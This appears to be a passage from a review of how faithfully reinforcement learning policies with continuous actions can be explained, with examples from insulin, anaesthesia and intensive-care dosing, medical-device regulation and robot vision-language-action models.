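Shefin and colleagues tested their explanations on 270 people, who watched videos of an agent and answered questions about which action it would probably take in a risky state, why it acted as it did and whether it would reach the goal safely. No question required a numerical answer. For agents with a safety method, participants were right 77.4% of the time with the full explanation, 73.7% with a graph that left out the critics' values, and 68.9% with the critics' values alone. For agents under attack without protection, the corresponding figures were 60.4%, 60.4% and 48.1%.

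People therefore did better on the protected agents, even though the graphs predicted those agents' actions less often. A protected agent's success may be easier to guess. Whatever the reason, good answers to such questions are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Other human studies measure something other than whether people can anticipate a model's outputs. Participants who worked through ICCTs calculated the outputs from a rule, and research on doctors who receive AI dose advice measures how the advice affects their prescriptions.

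*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* replaces the human participants with a language model, which reads an explanation and predicts the policy's decision in a new state of Crafter, an open-world survival game. The researchers trained three policies with different rewards, including one that loses points for attacking monsters, so a useful explanation has to convey how each policy behaves. Crafter's actions come from a list, so the test needs no margin. In a version for insulin, the language model could predict a rate, and the researchers could measure its average error. They would also have to test the model without the explanation, since it might predict a sensible dose from general medical knowledge.

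### Continuous inputs are hard to understand too

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. The volunteers saw either counterfactual explanations or causal ones, which give the reasons for a decision. They understood explanations that referred to categorical features more readily than those that referred to continuous features. The researchers also studied this distinction in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (2023) and an extended version (2024).

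This finding is about a system's inputs rather than its actions. For the toy pump, it would suggest that "the rate would be lower if the patient had not logged a meal" is easier to understand than "the rate would be lower if glucose were below 170". The second explanation would still involve a continuous input if the pump had only four settings. Some of the difficulty of explaining a dose may therefore come from the policy's continuous inputs.

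### The same task with both kinds of action

To measure how much harder continuous actions are to explain, researchers would need to apply the same explanations and tests to two versions of one task, one with discrete actions and one with continuous ones. Kohler and colleagues trained policies for both versions of Lunar Lander and Mountain Car but didn't compare the two. Xiong's and Terra's teams tested only discrete actions, and Shefin's team tested only continuous ones.

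The result might not favour discrete actions, because a policy with continuous actions can be shorter. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for the discrete version of Mountain Car, with one formula for each of the three actions. The car takes the action whose formula gives the highest value. Each formula has a weight for each of the two inputs and a constant, so the policy contains nine numbers. The continuous version has a single output, so a linear policy needs only one formula and three numbers. In Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs, the discrete version needs 36 numbers and the continuous one 18. The shorter policy is an advantage only if it flies the spacecraft as well as the longer one does.

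## Medical control: insulin, anaesthesia and intensive care

In a hospital, the person reading an explanation of a dose usually has to decide whether to give that dose. How much the explanation matters depends on the treatment. An anaesthetist can watch a drug take effect within minutes, but an insulin dose can look harmless for an hour and still cause dangerously low glucose later.

### Insulin pumps in simulation

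Researchers usually test learned insulin controllers on simulated patients, often with the UVA/Padova model, a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Lops, Ramdan and colleagues (2026) used this model to train a controller with PPO. Every three minutes, the policy receives the glucose reading, its recent trend, an estimate of the insulin still active in the body and the time of day. It outputs an insulin rate between 0 and 2 units per minute. Insulin under the skin has its largest effect an hour or more later, and by then the policy has made at least 20 more decisions.

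Two steps can change the policy's insulin rate before it reaches the patient. First, if the policy's distribution over rates is wide, a fixed rule combines 40% of the policy's rate with 60% of a rate suggested by a small language model. Safety rules then stop the insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL, cap the rate when glucose is between 90 and 110, and limit the change in rate at each step to 0.03 units per minute.

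Suppose glucose is 180, the pump is delivering 0.03 units per minute, and the policy outputs 0.05 with a wide distribution. If the language model outputs 4 units over 15 minutes, or about 0.27 per minute, the combined rate is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.18. But the last safety rule allows only 0.06. A faithful explanation of 0.06 is that the rate was 0.03 and could not rise any faster. Any combined rate above 0.06 would have had the same result. The width of the policy's distribution also needs explaining here, because it determines the language model's weight.

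Lops and colleagues generated the language model's training doses with the formula 0.05 × (glucose − 100) plus random noise, though they describe its advice as consistent with clinical guidelines. The model also receives the carbohydrates that a patient announces before a meal, but the formula does not include them. An explanation that attributed the model's dose to a meal would sound sensible but would probably be false.

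On ten simulated adults, the policy with safety rules kept glucose in range 72% of the time. Adding the language model raised this to 86%, while a PID controller achieved 59%. The PID controller used the simulator's default settings. Ikemoto and colleagues found that a well-tuned one could match a neural network. The combined controller also delivered more insulin than the policy alone, and Lops and colleagues accept that this may account for part of the improvement. They report that the action changed almost exactly as expected whenever a safety rule took effect. This supports explanations that cite the rules, but it doesn't show why the network chose the insulin rate it did.

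Other controllers act less often. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa, 2022) gave its simulated controller less frequent observations and rewards, so each dose has more time to work. *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* (Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou, 2016) trained an actor-critic algorithm to adjust two numbers each day: the background insulin rate and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. Clinicians already set both numbers by hand, so comparing a new value with yesterday's is much easier for them than reviewing 480 separate rates.

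### Insulin injections in hospital

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned policy on people. The system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. It divides the day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. The policy receives glucose readings, laboratory results, diagnoses, medicines and symptoms from the doctors' notes, and recommends doses between 1 and 40 units. Insulin pens usually deliver whole units, so in practice this range is close to an ordered list of 40 doses.

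Wang and colleagues used the records of 12,981 patients to train a patient model that predicts glucose, then trained the policy on both the records and the model's simulated responses. A term in the training objective also pulls each dose towards the one the doctor gave. A recommendation of 12 units may therefore reflect a prediction about glucose, doctors' habits, or both, so an explanation that mentions only the predicted glucose is incomplete.

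The reward scores each glucose reading from −1 to 1, using a standard formula for the risk of high and low glucose. The printed formula seems to have a misplaced bracket. With the usual formula, the score is 1 at about 112 mg/dL, 0 at 180, and −1 below 70 or above about 220. Like the in-range reward of Ikemoto and colleagues, it gives the same score to very high readings, such as 250 and 400.

A clinician can read the patient model's forecast of glucose after a dose, whereas TD-MPC2's predictions are not human-readable. The glucose forecasts were wrong by an average of 38 mg/dL, about a third of the width of the target range, so when the model predicts 160, the actual reading could be well above 180.

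Wang and colleagues compared the policy with 15 doctors on 226 doses, using the choices of three specialists as the reference. The policy's doses differed from the specialists' by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

In the trial, the system recommended doses for 16 patients for up to five days. Doctors reviewed the doses twice a day and adopted 90% of them. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last, and time in range rose from 61% to 86%. Time below 70 mg/dL stayed at just over 1%.

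These results are encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group. The patients were in hospital eating standard meals, so their glucose might have improved under ordinary care. Doctors could also reject any dose, so the safety results reflect their decisions as well as the system's doses. The doctors rated the interface 4.57 out of 5 for how understandable it was, but they may not have known why the policy chose its doses. Wang and colleagues call for larger trials at several hospitals.

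### Propofol during surgery

Anaesthetists infuse propofol into a vein to keep patients unconscious. Its effect appears within minutes, and a monitor can estimate it from the brain's electrical activity as the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 with a usual target of 40 to 60 during surgery. A controller reads the BIS and outputs an infusion rate, which it can update several times a minute. *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* describes a basic version of this controller, in which the reward rises as the BIS gets closer to its target, and equations for the drug's movement and effect simulate the patient.

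In 2022, Schamberg and colleagues published an actor-critic policy that outputs a continuous distribution over propofol rates. They trained it on varied simulated patients and used SHAP to see which inputs most influenced the dose. They also ran it on records of real operations, where its doses resembled the anaesthetists' doses. This test can't show what the policy's own doses would have done to the patients. If the policy recommended too little propofol at 10:00, the recorded BIS at 10:05 would still look fine, because the patient had received the anaesthetist's dose.

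*A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three later propofol controllers, published in 2023 and 2025, that use reinforcement learning. Researchers tested all three in simulation. One also controls remifentanil, a strong painkiller. Each drug strengthens the other's effect, so an explanation has to cover both infusion rates together, as with the joints of a robot arm.

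### Sedation and ventilation in intensive care

Patients on a ventilator may need sedation for days. *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses DDPG to learn propofol dosing from medical records. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) studied another sedative in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*. Delirium is a state of severe confusion that is common in intensive care. It can take days to develop, so a doctor can't tell from the next hour's readings whether today's dose was right.

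Ventilator settings have both fast and slow effects. Extra oxygen changes blood oxygen levels within minutes, while lung damage from too much pressure may take days to appear. Like most intensive care policies, the six-setting ventilator policies of Yousuf and colleagues were trained on records.

In *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Ren and Dong (2020) trained policies that decide every ten minutes whether to keep the patient on the ventilator and which of four levels of propofol to give. The inputs include heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen levels and ventilator readings. Training rewards stable vital signs and penalises differences from what the doctors did.

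The ventilation policy matched the doctors' decisions more than 99% of the time, but it could have done so largely by repeating the current setting, because one of its inputs is whether the patient is on the ventilator. For a patient who comes off once after 24 hours, always keeping the current setting would get 143 of 144 decisions right, or 99.3%. For propofol, where repeating the last decision would work less well, the policy matched the doctors' level only 41.5% of the time, and neither figure shows whether patients would do better under the policy.

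Liu and colleagues found 21 studies of reinforcement learning in intensive care from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them about drug doses. They concluded that researchers still needed to validate the methods in real clinical settings.

### Judging the size of a dose

Doctors seldom assess a dose from nothing. They often start from a protocol, such as this one for long-acting insulin, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline:

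| Glucose before breakfast (mg/dL) | Change in dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | −2 |
| 80–109 | 0 |
| 110–139 | +2 |
| 140–179 | +4 |
| 180 or more | +6 |

A protocol provides a foil, a dose to compare against, which continuous actions otherwise lack. At a glucose of 150, the protocol adds 4 units of insulin. If a policy adds 7, a doctor will probably want to know why it added 3 more than the protocol, not why it added 7 instead of 6.9. An engineer can answer this by attributing the difference between the two doses to the inputs. The share attributed to glucose would then include only the part of its effect that the protocol doesn't already cover, and the rest of the difference might come from, say, a recent change in kidney function. Near the edge of a glucose band, some of the difference comes from the protocol, which adds 2 more units at 140 than at 139.

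Medical practice can also supply the missing threshold for when two doses count as different. Wang and colleagues counted a recommendation as agreeing with the specialists' if it changed the dose in the same direction and was within 20% of theirs. The policy's recommendations met this standard 81% of the time.

The later a drug takes effect, the more a clinician has to rely on the explanation for the dose. An anaesthetist who sees the BIS fall too far can reduce the infusion. If an insulin dose is too high, most of the excess may still be under the skin when glucose starts to fall, and the clinician cannot remove it. The clinician therefore has to catch the mistake beforehand, by comparing the dose with a protocol, a forecast or the stated reasons.

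Intensive care often has no accepted right answer to compare a treatment with. Liu and colleagues report that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. In a simulation experiment described below, doctors' own fluid doses differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 mL per hour. With that much disagreement, a doctor can't easily spot a dose that is wrong by 100 mL per hour.

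### Faithful explanations of bad rules

An explanation can describe a policy correctly when the policy has learned the wrong lesson from its data. One cause is *confounding*, in which something that affects the doctor's choice also affects the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher dose of a drug saves lives, but doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients:

| Patients | Deaths on the low dose | Deaths on the high dose |
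|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 100 (20%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The high dose is better for both groups but looks worse overall. If the records don't show how ill each patient was, a policy trained on them will choose the low dose. "Low dose, because similar patients survived more often on low doses" would be a faithful explanation of the policy. If doctors followed the policy for all 200 patients, 70 would die, compared with 45 if everyone got the high dose. Testing the explanation against the policy would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in what the policy learned.

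*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes a sepsis policy that chooses among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour. For patients close to death, the policy consistently recommended vasopressors, whereas doctors gave them about 40% of the time and much less in the last ten hours. Some families had decided with the doctors to stop life-prolonging treatment, but the training data did not include those decisions. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore warn that the difference doesn't mean the doctors were treating patients badly.

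They also suggest, from the policy's predictions, that even one hour without treatment can be fatal in these states. The missing decisions could also explain these predictions. If doctors stopped the drug because a patient was already dying, the records would show death after stopping, whether or not the drug could have helped. Attributing the choice of a vasopressor to low blood pressure would be faithful and medically plausible, but it would not reveal this possibility.

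Wang and colleagues found that patients whose doses were close to the policy's had better glucose control. Differences between patients could explain this, as they could the survival figures of Lin and colleagues. Doctors and the policy may agree most often on patients who are easy to treat.

The other main danger is extrapolation, since a policy with continuous actions can output a dose that few or no patients in the records received. *Patient-Specific Sedation Management* presents the ability to recommend doses in new situations as a strength, but the data provide the least support in those situations. An attribution can show that low blood pressure raised a dose by 0.2, but not that nobody in the records had received so much. A display could also show how many similar patients received a similar dose. Nanayakkara and colleagues instead train several copies of their model on different samples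 of patients and measure how much the copies' outputs differ. The differences grew as patients deteriorated, probably because such states were rare in the data.

Researchers can try to use old records to estimate how well a new policy would do. A common method gives each recorded patient a weight. For each decision, it divides the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose by the probability that the doctors would, and the patient's weight is the product of these ratios. Over five days with seven decisions a day, a patient whose ratio is always 1.2 gets a weight of about 590, while one whose ratio is always 0.8 gets 0.0004. A handful of patients can therefore determine the result. The method fails for a policy that outputs one exact continuous dose, because the recorded dose almost never matches it and nearly every weight is zero.

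Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, examined such estimates for sepsis and for insulin in intensive care. Luo recommends comparing learned policies with simple rules and with models that only imitate doctors. For insulin, Luo developed a way to combine several estimates, and by these estimates the learned policies performed about as well as clinicians. Luo also tested language models on simulated diabetes patients and found unsafe doses and confused units in their written reasoning, so clinicians should check the arithmetic in such reasoning too.

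### How doctors respond to explanations

The most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023). They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor saw 16 patients on a screen, the first four for practice. For each patient, the doctor was shown either no advice, the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those suggestions with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of advice changed the chosen dose.

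| Advice shown | Shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. The shifts are absolute differences, so some would appear by chance even if the advice had no effect. Adding the explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

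However, the explanation was weak. The AI Clinician recommends the same doses for everyone in each of its 750 patient groups. The screen listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. At best, the list explains why the patient belongs to the group, but not why the group should get 300 mL instead of 200. Several doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of explanation adds little, but it doesn't settle whether explaining the dose itself would help.

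The experiment also couldn't show whether the advice improved the doses, because nobody knew the right doses. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and an average shift in doses can hide both effects. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, therefore used advice they had designed to be safe or unsafe. Nineteen doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses treated a mannequin in a simulated intensive care room. They chose doses, saw the advice with four explanations, then kept or changed their doses. The explanations covered similar training examples, differences in Q-values, predicted mortality and the most important inputs.

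Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant. The study included too few doctors (19) to rule out a real effect, and because all four explanations appeared together, it can't show how each would work alone.

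Doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe advice by 0.30 µg per kg per minute and from the safe advice by 0.04. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 mL per hour from the unsafe advice and 171 from the safe advice. Doctors therefore seem to have resisted the unsafe vasopressor doses, although those doses may have been further from normal practice.

Continuous doses made it possible to measure influence precisely:

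influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A doctor who starts at 100 mL per hour, sees advice of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.25, because they moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. With a choice between two drugs, a doctor can only switch or not switch. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between this score and how much doctors looked at the screen. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but again the ratings didn't match their behaviour, this time measured by where they looked. They gave the lowest rating, 1.4, to the training examples, even though examples could in principle warn them that a dose has little support in the data.

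In another simulation study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's advice. The advice clearly affects what doctors prescribe, but there is much weaker evidence that explanations help them decide when to follow it.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

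1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as continuous monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without directing a specific treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

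An insulin pump controller fails the first criterion, because a stream of glucose readings is a pattern. A program that recommended a vasopressor dose for the next hour would probably fail the third and fourth, because a single dose is a specific treatment output and the decision is urgent. FDA officials explain in a March 2026 presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when they have no time to consider other information. Software that fails a criterion remains a device under FDA oversight, but it isn't banned.

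The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. This policy seems unlikely to apply to most continuous doses, because if 2.6 units per hour is appropriate, 2.5 usually is too.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm generally works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical validation. It also recommends that the output include relevant patient information and identify unknowns such as missing data. These recommendations do not include an attribution for each dose, a comparison with other doses or a test of faithfulness. A developer could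 follow them all and still leave a doctor unable to tell why the software recommended 300 mL instead of 200 mL.

In the European Union, the main provision is Article 13 of the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but this doesn't require every system to have that ability. Article 13 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation or a measure of faithfulness, and the information it requires is for the deployer, not the patient.

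These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. This category includes most medical devices that use AI, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

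Article 13 may not apply to a learned insulin controller even after that date. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law. According to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the proposal would keep AI medical devices within the Act's scope but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could later adopt specific rules for them.

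## Robotic control: walking, manipulation and assistive machines

A walking or grasping policy may output dozens of actions every second, so nobody can review each one in advance as a doctor can often review a dose. Explanations of a robot's behavior therefore usually cover a whole movement, and people usually ask for them after something has happened.

### From network output to movement

Walking policies usually output a target angle for each joint about 50 times a second. A simple motor controller runs much faster than the policy and computes the torque:

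torque = k_p × (target angle − current angle) − k_d × joint speed

Here k_p sets how strongly the motor pulls towards the target, and k_d sets how strongly it damps the movement. Suppose k_p is 100, k_d is 2, the target is 0.5 radians, and the joint is at 0.4 and turning at 1 radian per second. The torque is 100 × 0.1 − 2 × 1 = 8 newton-metres. Ten milliseconds later the joint has reached 0.41 and the torque has dropped to 7, although the network has not produced a new output.

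The target angles can also be misleading. To hold a bent knee still against a load of 20 newton-metres, this controller needs a target 0.2 radians from the knee's actual angle. It would be wrong to say that the policy was moving the knee to the target angle, because it was using the gap between the two angles to support the robot's weight.

A humanoid with 23 joints would receive 1,150 targets a second at this rate. Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk in 2025, and one of their policies was unfit to deploy because of the way the arms swung. That swing is visible only over many steps, so explaining single targets would not reveal the problem.

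Policies for robot arms often control the hand instead of the joints. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) uses datasets in which each action has seven numbers: three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Hand movements are easier to explain than joint movements, since "up 2 cm" has a plain meaning. But a separate program usually converts the hand's movement into joint movements, so an explanation of the policy may not cover why the elbow hit a shelf.

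Other policies output chunks of future motion. For example, π0.5, a vision-language-action model with about three billion parameters, outputs 50 steps at a time. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) fine-tuned it to control a UR10e arm in seven tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts.

Like most vision-language-action models, this model learned by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can also train manipulation policies, as it did for Hu and colleagues' two-armed robot. Most of the methods below examine a trained network and don't depend on how it learned.

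### Exoskeletons and surgical robots

Assistive machines such as exoskeletons belong to both robotics and medicine. *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a hip exoskeleton's controller on a simulated person. Real people then used about 24% less energy walking with the exoskeleton than without it. The wearer feels the torque directly, so its size matters more than in most robots. But the same torque can help at one point in the stride and hinder at another, so a useful explanation has to describe its timing over the whole stride.

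*SRT-H* (2025) used only imitation to train a surgical robot. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body, succeeding every time. One network chooses the next instruction in ordinary language, and another converts the instruction and the camera images into movements. A surgeon can read the instruction to see which step the robot is attempting, but can't learn from it why the hand moved, say, 3 mm too far. Someone also still has to test whether the movements follow the instruction.

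### What people want to know

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want to ask the robots. None of the 12 question categories is about individual motor commands. The largest category, with 21.4% of the questions, covers details of what the robot did, such as the temperature it used to cook the food. Questions beginning with "why" made up 9.8%.

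Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each question. They gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle problems and ensure that it acted correctly, although these made up only 6.1% of the questions. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating. Most participants had no robotics experience, though, and an engineer looking for a faulty motor might well want to see the torques. For everyone else, a single torque is seldom worth explaining, because the next one can correct it and a different set of torques could have produced nearly the same movement.

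A language model can answer questions from a robot's records, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it may make up an answer if the records don't contain one. A robot that stores only joint angles has no direct record of when it gripped a cup or stopped trying to open a drawer, so someone has to define and detect such events. Inputs can be grouped similarly. Beylier and colleagues sum attributions over all the pixels of an object and average them over a fixed set of 50 inputs, which avoids inferring a strategy from a single frame.

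### Putting a named quantity inside the policy

Another way to explain a stretch of behaviour is to build a named intermediate quantity into the policy. Qin and Zhao (2026) did this in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* for a wheeled robot that senses obstacles with LiDAR. One part of the policy compresses 90 LiDAR inputs, and a second converts the result into a "mode" of two numbers, one for safety and one for efficiency. A third part uses the mode, the compressed readings and the robot's own state to output the robot's motion.

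In one simulated run, the mode started at 0.46 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency, when the robot was far from its target. It shifted towards safety near obstacles and towards efficiency when the way was clear. As the robot approached the target between obstacles, the safety value rose to 0.76. The mode is much easier to follow than a list of speeds. After training on four environments in turn, the policy succeeded in 89% to 100% of runs in each. It also worked on a real robot in two test areas with five targets each.

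The mode also sets the weights of five reward terms, including penalties for turning and for getting close to obstacles. A set of *fuzzy* rules does this. These rules can apply to a degree, so an obstacle can be partly "near". Qin and Zhao display which rules are active as an explanation of the robot's reasoning. But the reward is used in training and isn't an input to the robot's motion, so the rules explain how the robot would be scored at that moment, not how the network computed its speed.

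It is also unclear how much the mode determines the motion, because the last part of the policy receives the compressed sensor readings directly, and its output could depend very little on the mode. In a narrow corridor, two versions of the policy had similar success rates, but one stayed in a safety mode while the other moved towards efficiency. Qin and Zhao conclude that the first had copied a bias from its demonstrations. Alternatively, the mode may have little effect on how well the robot drives. Measuring the speed when only the mode changes and the sensor readings stay fixed would help to settle this. Their evidence is their own comparison of the mode with what a person would do on selected runs.

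### Teaching people by example

People can also learn a policy by watching well-chosen demonstrations, each of which rules out some possible rewards. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the best available route. If it takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If it crosses the mud when the detour would take six extra steps, the penalty for the mud can be at most that of six steps. A person who has narrowed down the rewards this way can predict the robot's route in a new place.

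Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether examples of mistakes help people learn robot policies, as they sometimes do in mathematics lessons. The study had 39 participants and two simulated robots. All participants saw the same demonstrations and then took practice tests. One group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes in an earlier study.

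None of the six hypotheses was supported. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly, either immediately (p = 0.53) or a day or so later (p = 0.87). The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse, and Narayan suggests that the techniques help people remember. But that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.59), and only 30 people returned for the second test, so the study is not good evidence for an effect on memory, though a larger one might find it.

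The robots moved on small grids and had only a few possible moves, so a wrong route was easy to recognise. A robot arm can take infinitely many paths to a cup, and most of the wrong ones look almost right. A teacher would have to choose errors large enough to see, such as passing over a person's hand instead of around it. The method should still work, because people are learning what the robot is rewarded for rather than its individual actions.

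### Reading and changing a robot's network

A vision-language-action model has no built-in mode to read, so researchers look for meaningful quantities inside its network. The simplest tool is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that predicts a quantity such as the height of the robot's hand. A readout can show that the network contains this information, but the network may not use it.

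*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) applies a well-known "ladder" of causal questions to robots. The first rung is seeing that two things occur together, the second is doing something and observing the effect, and the third is imagining what would have happened otherwise. A readout is on the first rung, while changing the network's internal numbers and watching the robot is on the second.

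Grant and colleagues show that detecting an instruction in a model does not mean the model will follow it. Their readouts identified the type of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, but when they instructed π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 97% of 30 attempts. With no instruction, its success fell from 93% to 6% in a set of tasks where the scene allowed several goals, and from 91% to 32% where the scene made the goal clearer. The model seems to use the instruction mainly to select a goal when the image allows more than one.

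Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for where this happens in π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7. They ran each model with a corrupted instruction, then replaced one layer's internal numbers with those from a run with the correct instruction and measured how much the error in the action changed. Reversing a direction, such as "left plate" to "right plate", or removing the instruction had a strong effect, while naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little. A faster method that estimates the effect from slopes agreed closely with the real replacement in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so slopes inside a network need checking just as slopes of its output do. Wulff and Cangelosi note that their experiments show whether and where words affect the action, but not whether the model interprets them correctly.

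### Steering the movement

If an internal quantity controls speed, changing it should change the speed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tested this with individual neurons. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed pattern to the network's running total, and they identified which words that pattern makes more likely. They then selected groups of neurons linked to words such as "slow" or "up", held those neurons' activity at a fixed value and measured the resulting motion.

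In simulation, activating the "fast" neurons produced 28% more hand movement on average than activating the "slow" ones. On a real UR5 arm, the "low" neurons lowered the path of the hand, but the "high" ones had little effect. The speed test on the arm measured only the movements the model predicted, because the arm always carried out the unmodified action. The "slow" neurons reduced the predicted speed, while the "fast" ones had little effect. Activating random neurons also had little effect, which suggests that the meaning of the neurons mattered.

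Buurmeijer and colleagues use a readout to decide how large a change to make. Let x be the internal numbers, w the readout's weights and b a constant, so that the reading is w·x + b. If the reading is too low, the smallest change that raises it to a target is

change = (target − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

Suppose w is (3, 4), the reading is 0.5 and the target is 1. The change is 0.5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.06, 0.08), which raises the reading by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. If the reading is already in the desired range, nothing changes.

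They tested this with π0.5 on a real arm, with 50 runs per method for each task. The arm had to pick up a full mug of coffee by the handle instead of the rim, choose a banana instead of a metal fork for a blender, and choose a glass bowl instead of a plastic one for an oven.

| Method | Mug by the handle | Banana | Glass bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Reworded instruction | 46% | 40% | 62% |
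| Neurons selected by the method of Häon and colleagues | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Readout and smallest change | 74% | 100% | 100% |

These are large effects on choices people care about. But the formula guarantees only the reading, and the arm still grasped the rim in 26% of runs. Even with 50 successes out of 50, the true failure rate could be nearly 6%.

### What an intervention leaves unexplained

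Grant and colleagues made a much larger change: they recorded π0.5's internal numbers during one task and copied them into the network, step by step, while it attempted another. Its actions were then closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the attempted one 99.6% of the time. On the real arm, copying the numbers from block stacking made the robot go for the blocks in all 26 runs when it was told to move the toy. Copying the numbers from moving the toy made it go for the toy in 18 of 26 runs when it was told to stack the blocks. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs.

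They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions, and that this explains why such models fail when objects move slightly. The percentages overstate the evidence for this, because they copied the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's actions. Very little computation remains there before the output, so the procedure comes close to replaying the recorded actions, and a replay would also send the arm to the old position. Without the copied numbers, the same arm went to the object's new position. The effect was also weaker in two of the other models, at 52% and 57%.

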